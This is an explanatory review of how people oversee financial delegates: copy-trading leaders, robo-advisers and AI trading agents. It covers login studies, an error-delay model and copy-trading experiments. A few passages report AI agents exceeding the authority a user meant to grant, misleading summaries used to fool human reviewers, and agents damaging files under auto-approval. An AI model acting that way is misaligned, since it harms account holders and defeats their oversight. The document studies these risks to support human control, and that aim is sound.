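# Delegating financial decisions to automated agents and the oversight users actually exercise

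## What users hand over, and how their oversight can be measured

Delegating a financial decision means letting someone or something else decide how to invest or spend one's money. People have long done this with human brokers and fund managers. Retail investors can now also delegate to strangers whose trades a platform copies into the investors' accounts, to software that builds a portfolio from a questionnaire and, since 2026, to AI programs connected to brokerage accounts and credit cards. Here, the *delegate* is whoever or whatever makes the decisions, and the *user* is the account holder, who hands them over and bears the gains and losses.

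*Oversight* is what the user then does to check and correct the delegate, such as looking at the account, refusing a trade, or stopping the delegate altogether. An account's return is poor evidence of oversight, because users can make or lose money whether or not they watch the account.

### The delegates

In copy trading, a *copier*'s account automatically repeats the trades of another trader, the *leader*. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Copy Trading* (2023) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, the leader may be another customer of the same broker or someone who posts trades on an outside platform. On some platforms the copier sets this up by clicking a button marked "autocopy", and ESMA treats that click as the copier's mandate to the firm.

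A robo-adviser is software that builds a portfolio, and often manages it afterwards, by fixed rules. It bases the portfolio on the user's answers to an online questionnaire about goals, income, other assets, risk tolerance and how long the money can stay invested. *Robo-Advisers*, a staff bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns that some of these services consider only limited information, and that clients are often responsible for updating it. If a client loses a job and does not report it, the portfolio will still be based on their old salary.

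An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to plan and carry out actions through connected accounts and tools. A robo-adviser follows rules set before the user arrives, whereas an AI agent works out its own steps from an instruction such as "keep my technology shares under a third", and may take different steps next time. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that those firms are beginning to explore agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and execute trades. In *agentic trading*, an AI agent places orders in a user's own brokerage account. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers were questioning the SEC about the practice's safety by July 2026, after Robinhood released AI trading tools.

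### One account, three arrangements

Delegates of the same kind can have different amounts of authority. Some robo-advisers wait for the client's approval and others trade without asking, and an AI agent can do either. For example, a user might have an account of $10,000, all in a broad stock fund, and a delegate that favours moving $4,000 into one company's shares. If those shares later fell by a quarter, the $4,000 holding would lose $1,000. What the user could have done about the loss would depend on how much authority the delegate had.

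A delegate that only advises needs only what the user tells it and perhaps permission to read the holdings. It can suggest a foolish trade, or one that would suit somebody else, because it does not know, for example, that the user needs $4,000 for next term's tuition. But the user has to place the order, and so can notice the problem before any money moves. FINRA's investor alert *Automated Investment Tools* also makes the user responsible for deciding whether and when to rely on the tool.

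With *confirmation*, the delegate proposes an action and the user must approve it before anything happens. (Brokers also use the word for the notice they send after a trade.) The delegate needs enough access to prepare an order and to send it once the user approves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes confirmation as requiring an AI agent to pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information about it, and proceed only after that person has made an explicit, recorded decision. Some systems offer a plain yes or no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also has a mode in which the person can change the details first.

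Under confirmation, the user can catch a bad trade before the money moves, provided that the prompt describes the trade. A prompt such as "Adjust your portfolio for growth?" would hide the $4,000 in one stock. An attacker might arrange this on purpose, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate that harmless-looking summaries could be used to fool human reviewers. Delay is also a risk, since a user on a plane cannot approve a sale that ought to happen today.

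The user's control also depends on whether the broker or the delegate's own software enforces the pause. A broker that holds the order until the user approves it prevents the delegate from bypassing the user. When the pause exists only in the delegate's software, the delegate already has the access it needs to trade alone, and the user is relying on that software to stop when it should.

*Discretion* is authority to trade or spend without asking the user each time. In a US brokerage account, the user makes the decisions unless they have granted this authority in writing, as the SEC's *How to Open a Brokerage Account* and FINRA's *Opening a Brokerage Account* both explain. The delegate then has standing access to place orders, and more can go wrong. It can buy the $4,000 of shares on a bad theory. A manager who earns commissions can trade far too often to collect more of them, a practice called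 churning. *Discretionary accounts*, from Hong Kong's investor education body, IFEC, warns against it. An AI agent can go beyond what the user meant to authorise, which Ruppert lists as a separate risk from acting without approval. The delegate may also have more than $10,000 to work with, because some application forms default to a margin account, which allows borrowing from the broker. If the delegate borrows another $10,000 and puts everything in those shares, the same fall costs $5,000, half of the user's money.

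The user learns of such a trade only after it has happened, from the broker's notice, an account statement or a login. Someone who opens only a monthly statement could find out four weeks later. The user can limit the damage with a *ring-fenced account*, a separate account holding, say, $10,000, which is the only money the delegate can touch. This protects the user's other money even if the user never checks the account, but it doesn't protect the $10,000.

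The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, classifies copy trading as portfolio management when trades execute automatically with no further action by the client, but not when the client must act before each trade. ESMA (2025) has since applied the same classification to crypto-assets.

### What users do, and what it fails to show

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. It adds that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Researchers cannot observe a user's vigilance directly, so they have to infer it from account records: logins, approvals and refusals, overrides, changed limits, and withdrawal.

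Logins are the easiest to count, but a login doesn't show that the user checked the account. Checking means comparing the account with what should be there. SEC staff tell customers to verify that their statements are correct and to report any transaction they did not make or authorise. Users may log in and look at other things. *Attention Utility*, by Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, found that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news about their stocks that they already know. Some data are more detailed than login counts. Gargano and Rossi's *Does it Pay to Pay Attention?* (2018) used unusually rich data on about 11,000 brokerage account holders, including the pages each one visited and the time spent on each. Time on the statements page may suggest that a user checked them, but cannot establish it. Login counts also miss oversight that happens elsewhere, such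 as on paper or through a trusted person who receives duplicate statements, an arrangement SEC staff suggest customers consider.

An approval shows that the user responded to a particular proposal, but not that they reviewed it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Outside finance, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 105 of 290 reports of AI agents harming users' files involved a problem with the user's review. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. At least six reports had both problems. One prompt asked for permission to run an ordinary-looking setup script, and approving it authorised whatever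 code the script contained.

These are all reports of harm, so they cannot show how often approval works. We would also need evidence about investors to know whether they tire in the same way. Still, a prompt that reads "rebalance portfolio" has the same defect as the script's prompt.

Refusals are better evidence of oversight than approvals, because a user who refuses a proposal usually has a reason. A lack of refusals is harder to interpret. If a user approves 100 proposals out of 100, the delegate may have been right every time, or the user may have read none of them, and the approval record is the same either way. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to know which proposals were bad, for example by planting some, and then check whether users catch them.

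An *override* happens when the user reverses something the delegate has done or is about to do, such as by selling the $4,000 of shares the next morning. It is good evidence that the user looked and disagreed, though no evidence that the user was right. Some overrides come from fear of a falling market rather than any view about the delegate.

Users can also change the limits on a delegate, such as the largest trade it may make, the risk score it uses, or the amount of money committed to copying another trader. Tightening a limit suggests that the user has thought about the delegate's authority, though they may only need the money for something else. An unchanged limit is harder to interpret, because a sensible cap set on the first day can keep working without the user's attention.

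Withdrawing money or revoking the delegate's authority is the strongest correction a user can make, and often the last. But people also withdraw money for unrelated reasons, such as paying for a wedding, so a withdrawal doesn't always show oversight. Staying is no clearer a sign of it. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) models clients for whom trust in a manager makes an investment feel less risky. They would rather hire a manager than invest alone, even though managers on average do worse than the market after fees. Such clients can stay for years without having compared the manager with anything.

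### Why a sensible user might look less

A user who logs in less after delegating, overrides nothing and changes no limits may be negligent. They may also never have been very active. In one study that followed account holders at the US pension provider TIAA-CREF for a dozen years, 73% never changed how they had divided their money. Or the user may be getting what they paid for, since the service is partly meant to save them attention.

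Kim, Maurer and Mitchell (2013), in *Time is Money*, who cite that study, work out the last possibility in a model of saving over a lifetime. Each year a person has one unit of time to divide:

work + leisure + φ = 1

Here φ is the share of a person's time spent managing their own investments, and it is zero in any year they leave those investments alone. In the model, φ is 9% for the young and 3% for people around fifty. The 3% is based on a US survey in which people spent 0.35 of roughly 13 discretionary hours a day on financial management. A person who hires an adviser pays a fee and gets that time back for leisure or work, and work also builds skills that raise later earnings. At the fees assumed in the model, the option to delegate is worth as much as a 1.2% rise in yearly consumption.

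A person who spends 0.35 hours a day on their finances spends about 128 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth roughly $2,555, a quarter of a $10,000 account. This overstates the time one small account needs, because the survey covered all of a person's finances. The average minimum balance that Kim and colleagues found among advisers for retail clients implies a yearly fee of about $3,400, so a human adviser would also be expensive. A cheap automated delegate is therefore appealing, but it would make little sense to hire one and still spend 128 hours a year reviewing its decisions. Ten minutes of review a month would take $40 worth of time a year, which is worthwhile if it catches a single $50 mistake.

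Pagel's *A News-Utility Theory for Inattention and Delegation in Portfolio Choice* offers a different explanation, based on how people feel about news. Bad news hurts more than good news pleases, so checking a fluctuating portfolio is unpleasant on average, even if the portfolio is a good one. The investor in her model therefore leaves the account unopened most of the time and is willing to pay a manager to rebalance it. In an extension of the model, the investor receives hints about the account's performance and ignores the account when bad hints are sufficiently informative. A wish to save time would not produce that pattern. If Pagel is right, some users will check least when the delegate is losing their money.

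Neither argument shows that an unwatched account is safe. Kim and colleagues assume that the adviser acts in the client's best interest and leave out conflicts of interest, so their client has nothing to check. Somebody has to check a real delegate. The SEC's *Opening an Investment Advisory Account* (2020) suggests that customers ask an adviser how regularly it will review the account, but that review is part of the adviser's own work, not a check on the adviser. A user who has stopped checking may assume that the firm's compliance staff or a regulator is checking instead, and may have no way to find out.

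Financial law addresses part of the problem by imposing duties on advisers and firms. *Suitability* is the duty to recommend or make only investments that fit the client's knowledge, means, aims and tolerance for risk. Meeting this duty depends on knowing the client. The Journal of Accountancy reported that SEC guidance from 2017 suggested robo-advisers consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information to conclude that their advice is suitable.

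*Fiduciary duty* is the duty of care and loyalty that an adviser owes a client, including the duty to act in the client's best interest. An adviser may pass a suitability test and still breach this duty, for example by picking the worse of two suitable funds because it pays the adviser more. In the US, *Regulation Best Interest* requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation.

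## When investors look at their accounts

Login records show how often investors look at their accounts. Most of the people in these records chose their own investments, so the figures serve as a baseline. People who delegate their decisions may look more or less often.

### Logins to retirement accounts

*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) draws on 2007 and 2008 records of about 1.2 million retirement accounts from Vanguard, a US fund company that also administers employers' pension plans. The study concentrates on a random sample of 100,000 accounts whose owners received no quarterly statements by post, because their logins give a fuller picture of how often they looked at their accounts.

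Over the two years, the median investor in the study logged in on 36 days and traded on one. A quarter logged in on 11 days or fewer and another quarter on 115 or more, while 2.7% never logged in. Because people looked so much more often than they traded, *Financial Attention* suggests that many may check their accounts just for the sake of looking.

The researchers counted how many investors logged in on each trading day and compared days that followed a fall in the Dow Jones index of US shares with other days, allowing for the day of the week. Logins were 9.5% lower after a fall. The researchers call this the *ostrich effect*: people look at their accounts less when they expect bad news. Logins were also lower after falls over the previous week or month. The one-day effect was still about 8% after the researchers allowed for these longer falls, front-page news about the stock market and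 expected volatility.

Volatility had a separate effect. A rise from 20 to 30 in the VIX index, which measures how much investors expect share prices to move, was associated with about 4% fewer logins. This fits poorly with the idea that people log in mainly to manage their investments, since a volatile market would seem to give them more to manage.

The ostrich effect reversed after very large falls. Sicherman and colleagues estimate that more people logged in after the Dow fell by more than roughly 3% in a day than after a day with no change. Such falls were rare and came mostly in the crash of late 2008, so this estimate depends on only a few observations. Gherzi and colleagues had earlier found, in a much smaller sample, that people look more after large moves in either direction, and took this as evidence against the ostrich effect. Both findings can be true if people avoid ordinary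 bad news but want to know how they are doing in a crisis.

Not everyone behaves this way. Many people logged in too rarely for the researchers to classify them. Among those with a statistically clear pattern, 79% looked less after the market fell and 21% looked more. People who showed the effect strongly in 2007 also tended to show it in 2008, though the correlation was moderate (0.39).

Among investors who held no shares, the proportions nearly reversed. Vanguard had 66,468 such accounts, and 67% of those with a clear pattern looked more after the stock market fell. Their bonds may have been gaining value, or they may have enjoyed having avoided the losses. Being busy or tired of financial news is unlikely to be the only reason shareholders log in less after a bad day, since that should have kept bondholders away too.

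Men logged in on about 95 days over the two years and women on about 65. People with larger balances also logged in more often. Logins fell with age between 20 and 40, then rose until about 60. A fall in the Dow cut the chance of a login the next day by an estimated 2.1 percentage points for a 45-year-old and 3.5 points for a 65-year-old, before any adjustment for sex or wealth. This reaction was stronger among men and people with large accounts, the same groups that logged in more often overall.

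Looking away may not have harmed these investors. Retail investors often sell after a fall and miss the recovery, and someone who doesn't log in cannot sell. People who showed the ostrich effect traded less after market falls than other investors did. But the records don't include what anyone bought or sold, so the researchers could not test whether this saved them money. Overall trading hardly changed after a fall, because fewer people logged in but those who did were more likely to trade.

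These records predate the widespread use of phone apps. Vanguard's *How America Saves 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of participants in its plans used the website in 2025 and 29% used the app. Among app users, 67% opened their accounts more than once a month, compared with 22% of website visitors. The app may make people look more, or people who like to look may install it. However, a Vanguard news release (2026) reports that only 5% of participants made trades, so most people who looked at their accounts did not trade.

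### Looking again at good news

An investor who hears that the Dow has fallen still doesn't know exactly what happened to their own account. They may avoid looking because they don't want to learn bad news, or because they don't want to dwell on bad news they already know. The distinction matters for oversight because a user who dislikes dwelling on losses may not look even after someone has told them about the problem.

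Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tried to separate the two. They used records from 2012 to 2016 for 97,385 accounts at Barclays Stockbroking, a UK broker that carries out customers' orders without giving advice. The median account held about three stocks, with 8.4 days between logins and 70 days between trades. Unlike the Vanguard data, these records let the researchers calculate the daily value of each stock in each account.

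The researchers first looked at the five trading days after someone bought a stock, provided the person made no other trades in that time. If the new stock had risen the day before, the person was 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in, compared with a baseline of about 45%. Part of that difference arose because the rest of the portfolio and the market often rise on the same days. After the researchers adjusted for both, a gain still raised the chance of a login by 1.5 points.

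If people had been logging in to find out whether the stock had gone up or down, they should have logged in equally often in both cases. They didn't, so they must already have had some idea. But an investor who had heard that the stock rose might not have known by how much, and could still have learned that by logging in.

Weekends remove most of that doubt. Share prices do not change between Saturday and Sunday, so someone who logs in on both days learns nothing new about their value the second time. Among people who had already looked once while the market was closed, those whose latest stock had gained on the last trading day were about one percentage point more likely to look again, a relative increase of 4.9%. The researchers excluded cases where the person traded when the market reopened. Sicherman and colleagues had found a similar pattern at Vanguard, where more people logged in on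 both Saturday and Sunday after a good week.

*Attention utility* is the enjoyment of looking at good news. The effect is modest. At Barclays, it was less than half as large among women as among men, and portfolio size made no detectable difference. At Vanguard, however, wealthier investors reacted more strongly to market falls.

The researchers then ran three online experiments. In the first, they asked UK investors to name the most valuable stock they had held for at least six months, then emailed them its performance over that period. The same email offered £1 for completing a second survey about the stock, so participants knew how it had performed before they decided. About 26% of those with a losing stock took the survey, and the rate was five percentage points higher among those with a winning stock. People with losing stocks were giving up money, though only a small amount, to avoid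 thinking about them.

The second experiment offered some participants £2 instead. Doubling the payment raised participation by 2.9 points, while having a winning stock raised it by 4.6. The authors conclude that a gain motivates people more than double pay, but both estimates are imprecise enough that double pay could have the larger effect.

In the third experiment, with US investors, the researchers left the exact figures out of some invitations and promised them to anyone who took the survey. This offer should have appealed more to people who wanted information, but it did not increase participation. The result for gains was mixed this time. Investors whose stock had beaten the S&P 500 were 7.4 percentage points more likely to take part, but a gain in the stock's own price made no clear difference.

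The researchers did not randomly assign people to winning or losing stocks, so the two groups could differ in other ways. They think such differences are unlikely to explain the results, since stock returns over six months are largely random.

The Barclays records also suggest that avoiding the sight of one loss can lead people to neglect the rest of an account. When a recently bought stock had gained the day before, the investor was about 10% more likely to trade a different stock. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the person had logged in. If gains had made people keener to trade, the extra logins should have led to trades more often than usual, but they did not. Similarly, a user with a delegate might avoid checking the account because of one losing position and miss an unrelated mistake.

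Losses may also reduce trading for other reasons. Barber et al., who studied customers of a large Chinese brokerage from 2021 to 2023, found that people with unrealised losses were less likely to buy new stocks. They point out that investors may pay for new stocks by selling old ones, so someone who refuses to sell at a loss may lack the cash to buy. That could explain some of the drop in purchases at Barclays, but not why people also sold less.

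### Could it be rational to look away?

Checking an account takes effort, and doing so might be worth less after bad news. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) models an investor who pays a cost for each update and chooses when to get one. In one example, the good state of the market offers high returns but also high risk, so the investor has to be quite sure the market is in that state before investing heavily. That investor waits more than twice as long to check again after bad news as after good news, even though the investor doesn't dislike bad news in itself.

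Dislike of news could produce the same pattern, as it does in Pagel's model. Andries and Haddad, whose work UCLA Anderson Review summarises, also model investors who avoid information, and expect them to pay less attention when share prices are low or volatile. This fits the Vanguard results well.

The falls in logins at Vanguard do not show which of these explanations is right. The weekend logins are harder to reconcile with any of them, because investors had nothing new to learn about their shares on a Sunday. Investors might look again to think over a trade they never make, but it is not obvious why they would do so more often after a gain. Pleasure in looking therefore explains some logins, though not necessarily most. The same person could also decide not to log in one day to save effort and another day to avoid seeing a loss.

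It is less clear whether people feel this way about a delegate's results. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest that investors enjoy looking at gains partly because they made the decision themselves. Users might take less pleasure in a delegate's gains and find its losses easier to face, since they can blame the delegate. Logins by people who have adopted robo-advice are better evidence of this.

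### How long an error can last

A simple model shows why the frequency of checks matters. Suppose a delegate starts making a mistake and repeats it until the user notices, for example by buying shares the user has ruled out. The user checks *r* times a day on average, and each check catches the mistake with probability *p*. It takes 1/*p* checks on average to catch it, and the checks are 1/*r* days apart on average, so:

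expected delay = 1/(*rp*) days

A user who checks once a week and catches half of errors each time has *r* = 1/7 and *p* = 1/2, which gives an expected delay of 14 days. In this model, about one in seven errors would last more than four weeks.

If the user checked 9.5% less often, the delay would rise to 14/0.905, or about 15.5 days. This calculation uses the Vanguard figure as an illustration and probably overstates its effect, because it applies the 9.5% to every check one person makes. The figure is the fall in the number of people who logged in on the day after a market decline.

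Differences between people matter far more. Suppose investors had a 50% chance of noticing an error on each day they logged in. A Vanguard investor who logged in on 115 days in two years would take about 13 days on average to notice one. The average delay would be 41 days for someone who logged in on 36 days, and 133 days for someone who logged in on 11.

The cost of a delay depends on how often the delegate trades. If it makes *n* faulty trades a day and each costs *c* dollars, the expected loss is *nc*/(*rp*). The table assumes each faulty trade costs $5.

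| Faulty trades | Expected loss with weekly checks | Expected loss with 9.5% fewer checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 a week | $10 | $11 |
| 1 a day | $70 | $77 |
| 20 a day | $1,400 | $1,547 |

The same lapse in attention costs the user of the slowest delegate $1 and the user of the fastest $147. To limit the loss from 20 faulty trades a day to $70, the user would have to check nearly three times a day instead of once a week. At 200 faulty trades a day, the delegate would use up a $10,000 account in ten days, which is shorter than the expected delay with weekly checks.

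The model assumes that checks are independent, so a user who misses an error once has the same chance of catching it next time. Real users may miss the same error repeatedly because they don't understand it. If a user always recognises half of errors and never recognises the other half, they will catch the first kind in about a week by checking weekly, but they won't catch the rest however often they check. The value of *p* also depends on what the user looks at, since someone who reads only the balance may not see a faulty trade.

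The model also assumes that checks come at random times, at a constant average rate. Checking every Sunday would cut the 14 days to 10.5, because the first check would come, on average, half a week after a new error. An alert after each trade could shorten the delay further if the user read it. Login records show that the rate isn't constant in practice. If a delegate put too much of an account into one rising share, the user might log in more often, pleased with the balance, and see no reason to question the trades.

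## Copy trading in the laboratory and on live platforms

Most of the investors in those login records chose their own investments. Copiers hand that choice to a leader, usually someone they have never met. They can exercise oversight when they pick the leader and later when they review what the leader has done and decide whether to keep copying. Researchers have learned a good deal about how copiers pick leaders but very little about how they monitor them afterward.

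### How copying works

A copier usually starts from a ranking. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer report in *Copy Trading* (2018) that platforms rank traders by measures such as their return over the past month or the share of their trades that made money. Users can narrow the list by country, market or time active, and some platforms add a risk score. On eToro, one of the largest platforms, a trader's profile shows a risk score from 1 to 7, past returns and current holdings, according to Finder.

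The copier then picks a leader, commits some money and clicks a button. The platform repeats the leader's trades in the copier's account, at the same time and in proportion. If the leader puts 1% of their portfolio into a stock, the platform puts 1% of the committed money into it too. The two can therefore have very different sums at stake. In an example from *Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2024), a leader with $100 spends $10 on an asset, and a copier with $10,000 automatically spends $1,000 on it. On TraderWagon, one of the two cryptocurrency platforms in the study, copiers could also set fixed amounts.

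The copier approves nothing after the first click, so the leader has discretion. *A Primer on Social Trading Networks* (Doering, Neumann and Paul, 2015) reports that the pioneer platforms mainly let users approve each trade by hand, and that automatic copying later became the usual form. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* (Liu, Nacher and colleagues, 2014) examined 28.5 million trades made on a currency and commodities platform between 2010 and 2012. Automatic copies made up 67.6% of the trades, while trades that users picked out and copied one at a time made up 0.6%. One click on a leader can produce hundreds of trades, so the numbers of decisions differed by less than this, but few people seem to have wanted to decide case by case.

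A copier can stop at any time. The platform then closes all the copied positions at the current market price, so leaving a losing leader turns a paper loss into a real one. Some platforms also let copiers set a stop-loss on a leader, which ends the copying automatically once losses reach a chosen level. A copier who commits $1,000 and sets the level at $800 should lose at most about $200 even without watching the account, although a sudden fall in prices could make the loss larger. Because a stop-loss reacts only to the balance, it would not catch a leader who doubled the risk while still making money.

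Platforms pay leaders in several ways. eToro pays them according to how many people copy them, and eToro (2025) advertised no management fee for copiers when it opened the service to US customers. ZuluTrade paid leaders about 0.005% of the trading volume they generated, whether the trades won or lost, which gave them a reason to trade too often. TraderWagon paid leaders 10% of each copier's profits. If 100 copiers each commit $1,000 to a TraderWagon leader who gains 20%, they make $20,000 and the leader collects $2,000 of it. If the leader loses 20%, the copiers lose $20,000 and the leader owes them nothing.

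A leader with $100 of their own in the account therefore has good reason to gamble. Some platforms try to discourage this with a *high-water mark*, under which leaders earn a fee only on profits that lift the account above its previous peak. Doering and colleagues cite evidence from hedge funds that such contracts reduce excessive risk-taking.

### Why lucky gamblers top the rankings

A hypothetical platform has 100 leaders, none with any skill. Eighty are cautious, and each gains or loses 2% a month with equal probability. The other twenty are bold, and each gains 30% or loses 35% a month with equal probability. The bold leaders lose 2.5% a month on average, so nobody should want to copy them.

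After one month, about ten of the bold leaders are up 30% and take the top places in a ranking by profit. Those who lost are at the bottom, where few people look. After three months, two or three bold leaders will probably have won every month, and their accounts will be up about 120% (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2). The best cautious leader will be up 6%. A copier who now puts $1,000 with the top leader has an even chance of gaining $300 or losing $350 in the next month.

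If some leaders are skilled, a good record is some evidence of skill, but a short record is weak evidence when leaders take very different risks. Adjusting returns for volatility would not solve the problem here, because the record of a leader who has won three times in a row contains no bad month for the adjustment to capture.

Leaders can also guarantee themselves a winning portfolio. TraderWagon allowed each leader up to six portfolios and ranked them separately. Kawai and colleagues describe how a leader could bet on a price rise in one portfolio and a fall in another, then close the loser, advertise the winner and collect commissions, having risked almost nothing overall. The researchers did not establish how many leaders did this deliberately, but they found one whose portfolio reached the front page in February 2023 and who then opened and closed a string of others, most of them at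 a loss within days.

### The Heidelberg experiment

In *Copy Trading* (*Management Science*, 2020), Apesteguia and colleagues tested whether copying leads people to take more risk. The experiment had 176 participants from a student pool at the University of Heidelberg. The figures here come from the 2018 working paper.

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers first had each participant choose one of four lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes. Participants then chose one of four assets designed to match the lotteries in risk.

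| Lottery prizes | Matching asset | Price change each period | Chance of a crash each period |
|---|---|---|---:|
| €8.00 or €7.20 | A | none | 0% |
| €15.00 or €6.40 | B | +5% or −4% | 0% |
| €18.60 or €4.00 | C | +5.5% or −3% | 1% |
| €20.80 or €0.80 | D | +10% or −3% | 4% |

The match rests on a standard model of how people value money:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here *x* is the payoff and *r* measures dislike of risk. When *r* is 1, the formula becomes log *x*. Someone with an *r* above 5 should choose the first lottery and asset A, someone with an *r* between 0.34 and 5 the second lottery and asset B, and someone with an *r* between −0.17 and 0.34 the third lottery and asset C. Only people with an *r* below −0.17, who enjoy risk, should choose the fourth lottery and asset D.

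Every asset started at a price of 100, worth €20, and lasted up to 40 periods, and the owner could sell in any of them. If an asset crashed, its price fell to 50 and stayed there. Asset D had about an 80% chance of crashing before the end. Anyone who held it for all 40 periods would have finished with about 118 on average, compared with 122 for B and 127 for C. Participants knew these rules and could simulate the risky assets as often as they liked before choosing.

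Participants chose and sold an asset in each of two rounds. Before the second round, 80 people received no new information. Another 48 saw a list of those 80 people's first-round choices and profits, ranked from highest to lowest profit, with five names per screen. The remaining 48 saw the same list with a copy button beside each name. Those who pressed it received the second-round earnings of the person they copied, without knowing which asset that person had chosen in that round.

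| Group in the second round | People | Chose asset D, or copied someone who had |
|---|---:|---:|
| No information | 80 | 32.5% |
| Information only | 48 | 47.9% |
| Information and copy button | 48 | 65% |

Judging by their lottery choices, only 3 of the 176 participants should have wanted asset D. In the group with the copy button, 17 people copied someone. Of these, 12 copied the top earner and 15 copied someone who had held D in the first round. Among the 31 who had the button but chose for themselves, 51.6% took D, about the same share as in the group that had only information.

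The list also affected when people sold. Those who chose D after seeing the list held the asset for about 21 periods on average, compared with 11 in the group without information.

The table probably overstates the effect of the list. In the first round, 15% of the group without information chose D, while the published totals imply that about 27% of the other two groups did so before they had seen anything. The share then rose by 17.5 points in the group without information and by about 29 points in the other two combined. By this comparison, the list and the button together added about 12 points, half the final difference between the groups.

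The button's separate effect is less certain. The groups with and without it differed by 17 points, but with 48 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The researchers also recorded how far down the list people read. Of those with the button, 29% stopped after the first five names, compared with 4% of those with information alone. People who stopped there saw none of the bad results from asset D. About 40% of those with the button looked at the five lowest earners, compared with more than 54% of those without it. The option to copy may have led people to check less, or those who had already decided to copy the winner may have seen no need to read on.

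Cautious people were more likely to copy. In the simplest model, choosing a lottery one step safer was associated with a 33% higher probability of copying. The estimate rests on only 17 copiers, and it weakened when the researchers controlled for other characteristics. If it holds, copying attracts the people for whom a leader who takes large risks is least suitable.

The group with the copy button nevertheless earned the most on average. The top-ranked leader, whom 12 people had copied, had been a gambler but unexpectedly switched to the moderate asset B in the second round and did well. The copiers' profit is therefore not evidence that they chose well, and a leader on a live platform could just as easily switch from B to D.

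Copiers in the experiment could not watch a leader or stop copying, so it provides no evidence about monitoring. The researchers suspect that the effect on risk-taking is stronger on live platforms, where people join to copy others and the role of luck is harder to see.

### How copiers choose on live platforms

Joseph, Riedl and colleagues (2025), in *When Influence Misleads*, studied 164,634 eToro traders over about six months in 2013, when the platform dealt mainly in currencies. Of these, 73% copied at least one trade automatically. Each time someone began copying a leader, the researchers also picked another trader whom that person was not copying. They then estimated what made a trader more likely to be the one chosen:

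log-odds of copying = constants + 0.34 × recent return + 15.68 × popularity

Recent return is the trader's average return over the last 30 days, and popularity is the number of people already copying the trader. The constants allow for differences between copiers and between days. The ratio of the coefficients depends on how the researchers rescaled the two measures, so popularity did not necessarily matter 46 times as much as returns. Popularity was still a much stronger predictor, even though its average correlation with recent returns was only 0.11.

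Copiers may have picked names near the top of the page rather than sought out popular leaders. If the platform displayed popular leaders prominently, the records would look the same either way.

Kawai and colleagues could examine this more directly because the two platforms they studied ranked leaders differently. TraderWagon sorted portfolios by percentage return over 30 days, and Bybit by the total profit of a leader's copiers over seven days. They measured popularity as the share of a portfolio's copier places in use. On each platform, people followed the measure that the page displayed by default. On TraderWagon, before a redesign, the correlation between popularity and rank by 30-day return had a strength of 0.53, compared with 0.20 for rank by lifetime profit. On Bybit, it was 0.25 for 30-day return and 0.65 for copiers' total profit.

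A place on the first page of TraderWagon's ranking raised the typical portfolio's popularity by about 22 percentage points. For a portfolio not on the first page, an extra 100 percentage points of return added at most 3 points. In March 2023 TraderWagon moved the full ranking off its front page and began sorting it by seven-day returns. The advantage of a high 30-day rank then fell to about 13 points, as one would expect if copiers follow the display. Copiers were making these choices with meaningful sums, on average $1,000 to $2,000 per portfolio.

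Bybit's ranking also favors leaders who already have many copiers. A leader with 1,000 copiers who each make $5 ranks above one with 20 copiers who each make $200, and the higher rank then attracts more copiers. Copying is also concentrated on eToro, where the top 5% of copied traders accounted for 93% of all copying relationships in May 2018.

Röder and Walter (2019), in *What Drives Investment Flows into Social Trading Portfolios?*, studied more than 5,300 portfolios that investors could buy as exchange-traded products. Higher past returns attracted more money, but almost only among the best performers. Investors responded more to raw returns than to returns adjusted for market risk factors.

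*To follow or not to follow* (Dorfleitner, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) compared several strategies that a copier could use for choosing leaders. Picking those with the highest accumulated returns led to high losses. Taking volatility into account improved the results, and only strategies that used information about risk made money. Even these did not beat the market after costs and standard adjustments for risk. Leaders with more followers did not earn higher returns. Apesteguia and colleagues, however, summarise an earlier eToro study by Pan, Altshuler and Pentland as finding that the traders with followers were often, though not always, the most successful.

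### What copiers earned

In the 2013 eToro records, automatically copied trades lost 0.61% on average, while trades that the same people placed themselves lost 0.07%. People who never copied roughly broke even. Comparing trades by the same people helps rule out that copiers were simply worse traders, although the two sets of trades may have differed in timing or risk.

Liu and colleagues found more flattering results in the earlier records. About 83% of automatically copied trades made money, a much higher share than for trades people placed themselves, so a copier who logged in and counted winning trades would have thought the leader excellent. But the average winning trade gained 0.18% and the average losing trade lost 0.9%, so one loss cancelled about five wins. The researchers reported an overall average gain of 0.03%, though their rounded figures for wins and losses imply a slight loss.

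Doering and colleagues tracked 150 leaders through 2012, each with at least 50 followers at the start of the year. The median leader returned 0.07% a week, compared with 0.27% for the median mutual fund category. The better half of the leaders returned 0.48%, but nobody could have identified them in advance. The leaders also took more risk, typically losing about 7% in their worst 5% of weeks, twice as much as the mutual funds.

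Most of these trades were in currencies or similar instruments, often with borrowed money. The platform Liu and colleagues studied allowed positions of up to 400 times the trader's stake, so a 0.25% price move in the wrong direction could wipe out the stake. Someone who copies an unleveraged share portfolio today faces different risks. *Benefits from social trading?* (2016) examined certificates that track traders' portfolios on the platform wikifolio and found that, on average, the certificates did not beat the market, a much milder result than the losses on eToro.

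### Watching a leader, and leaving one

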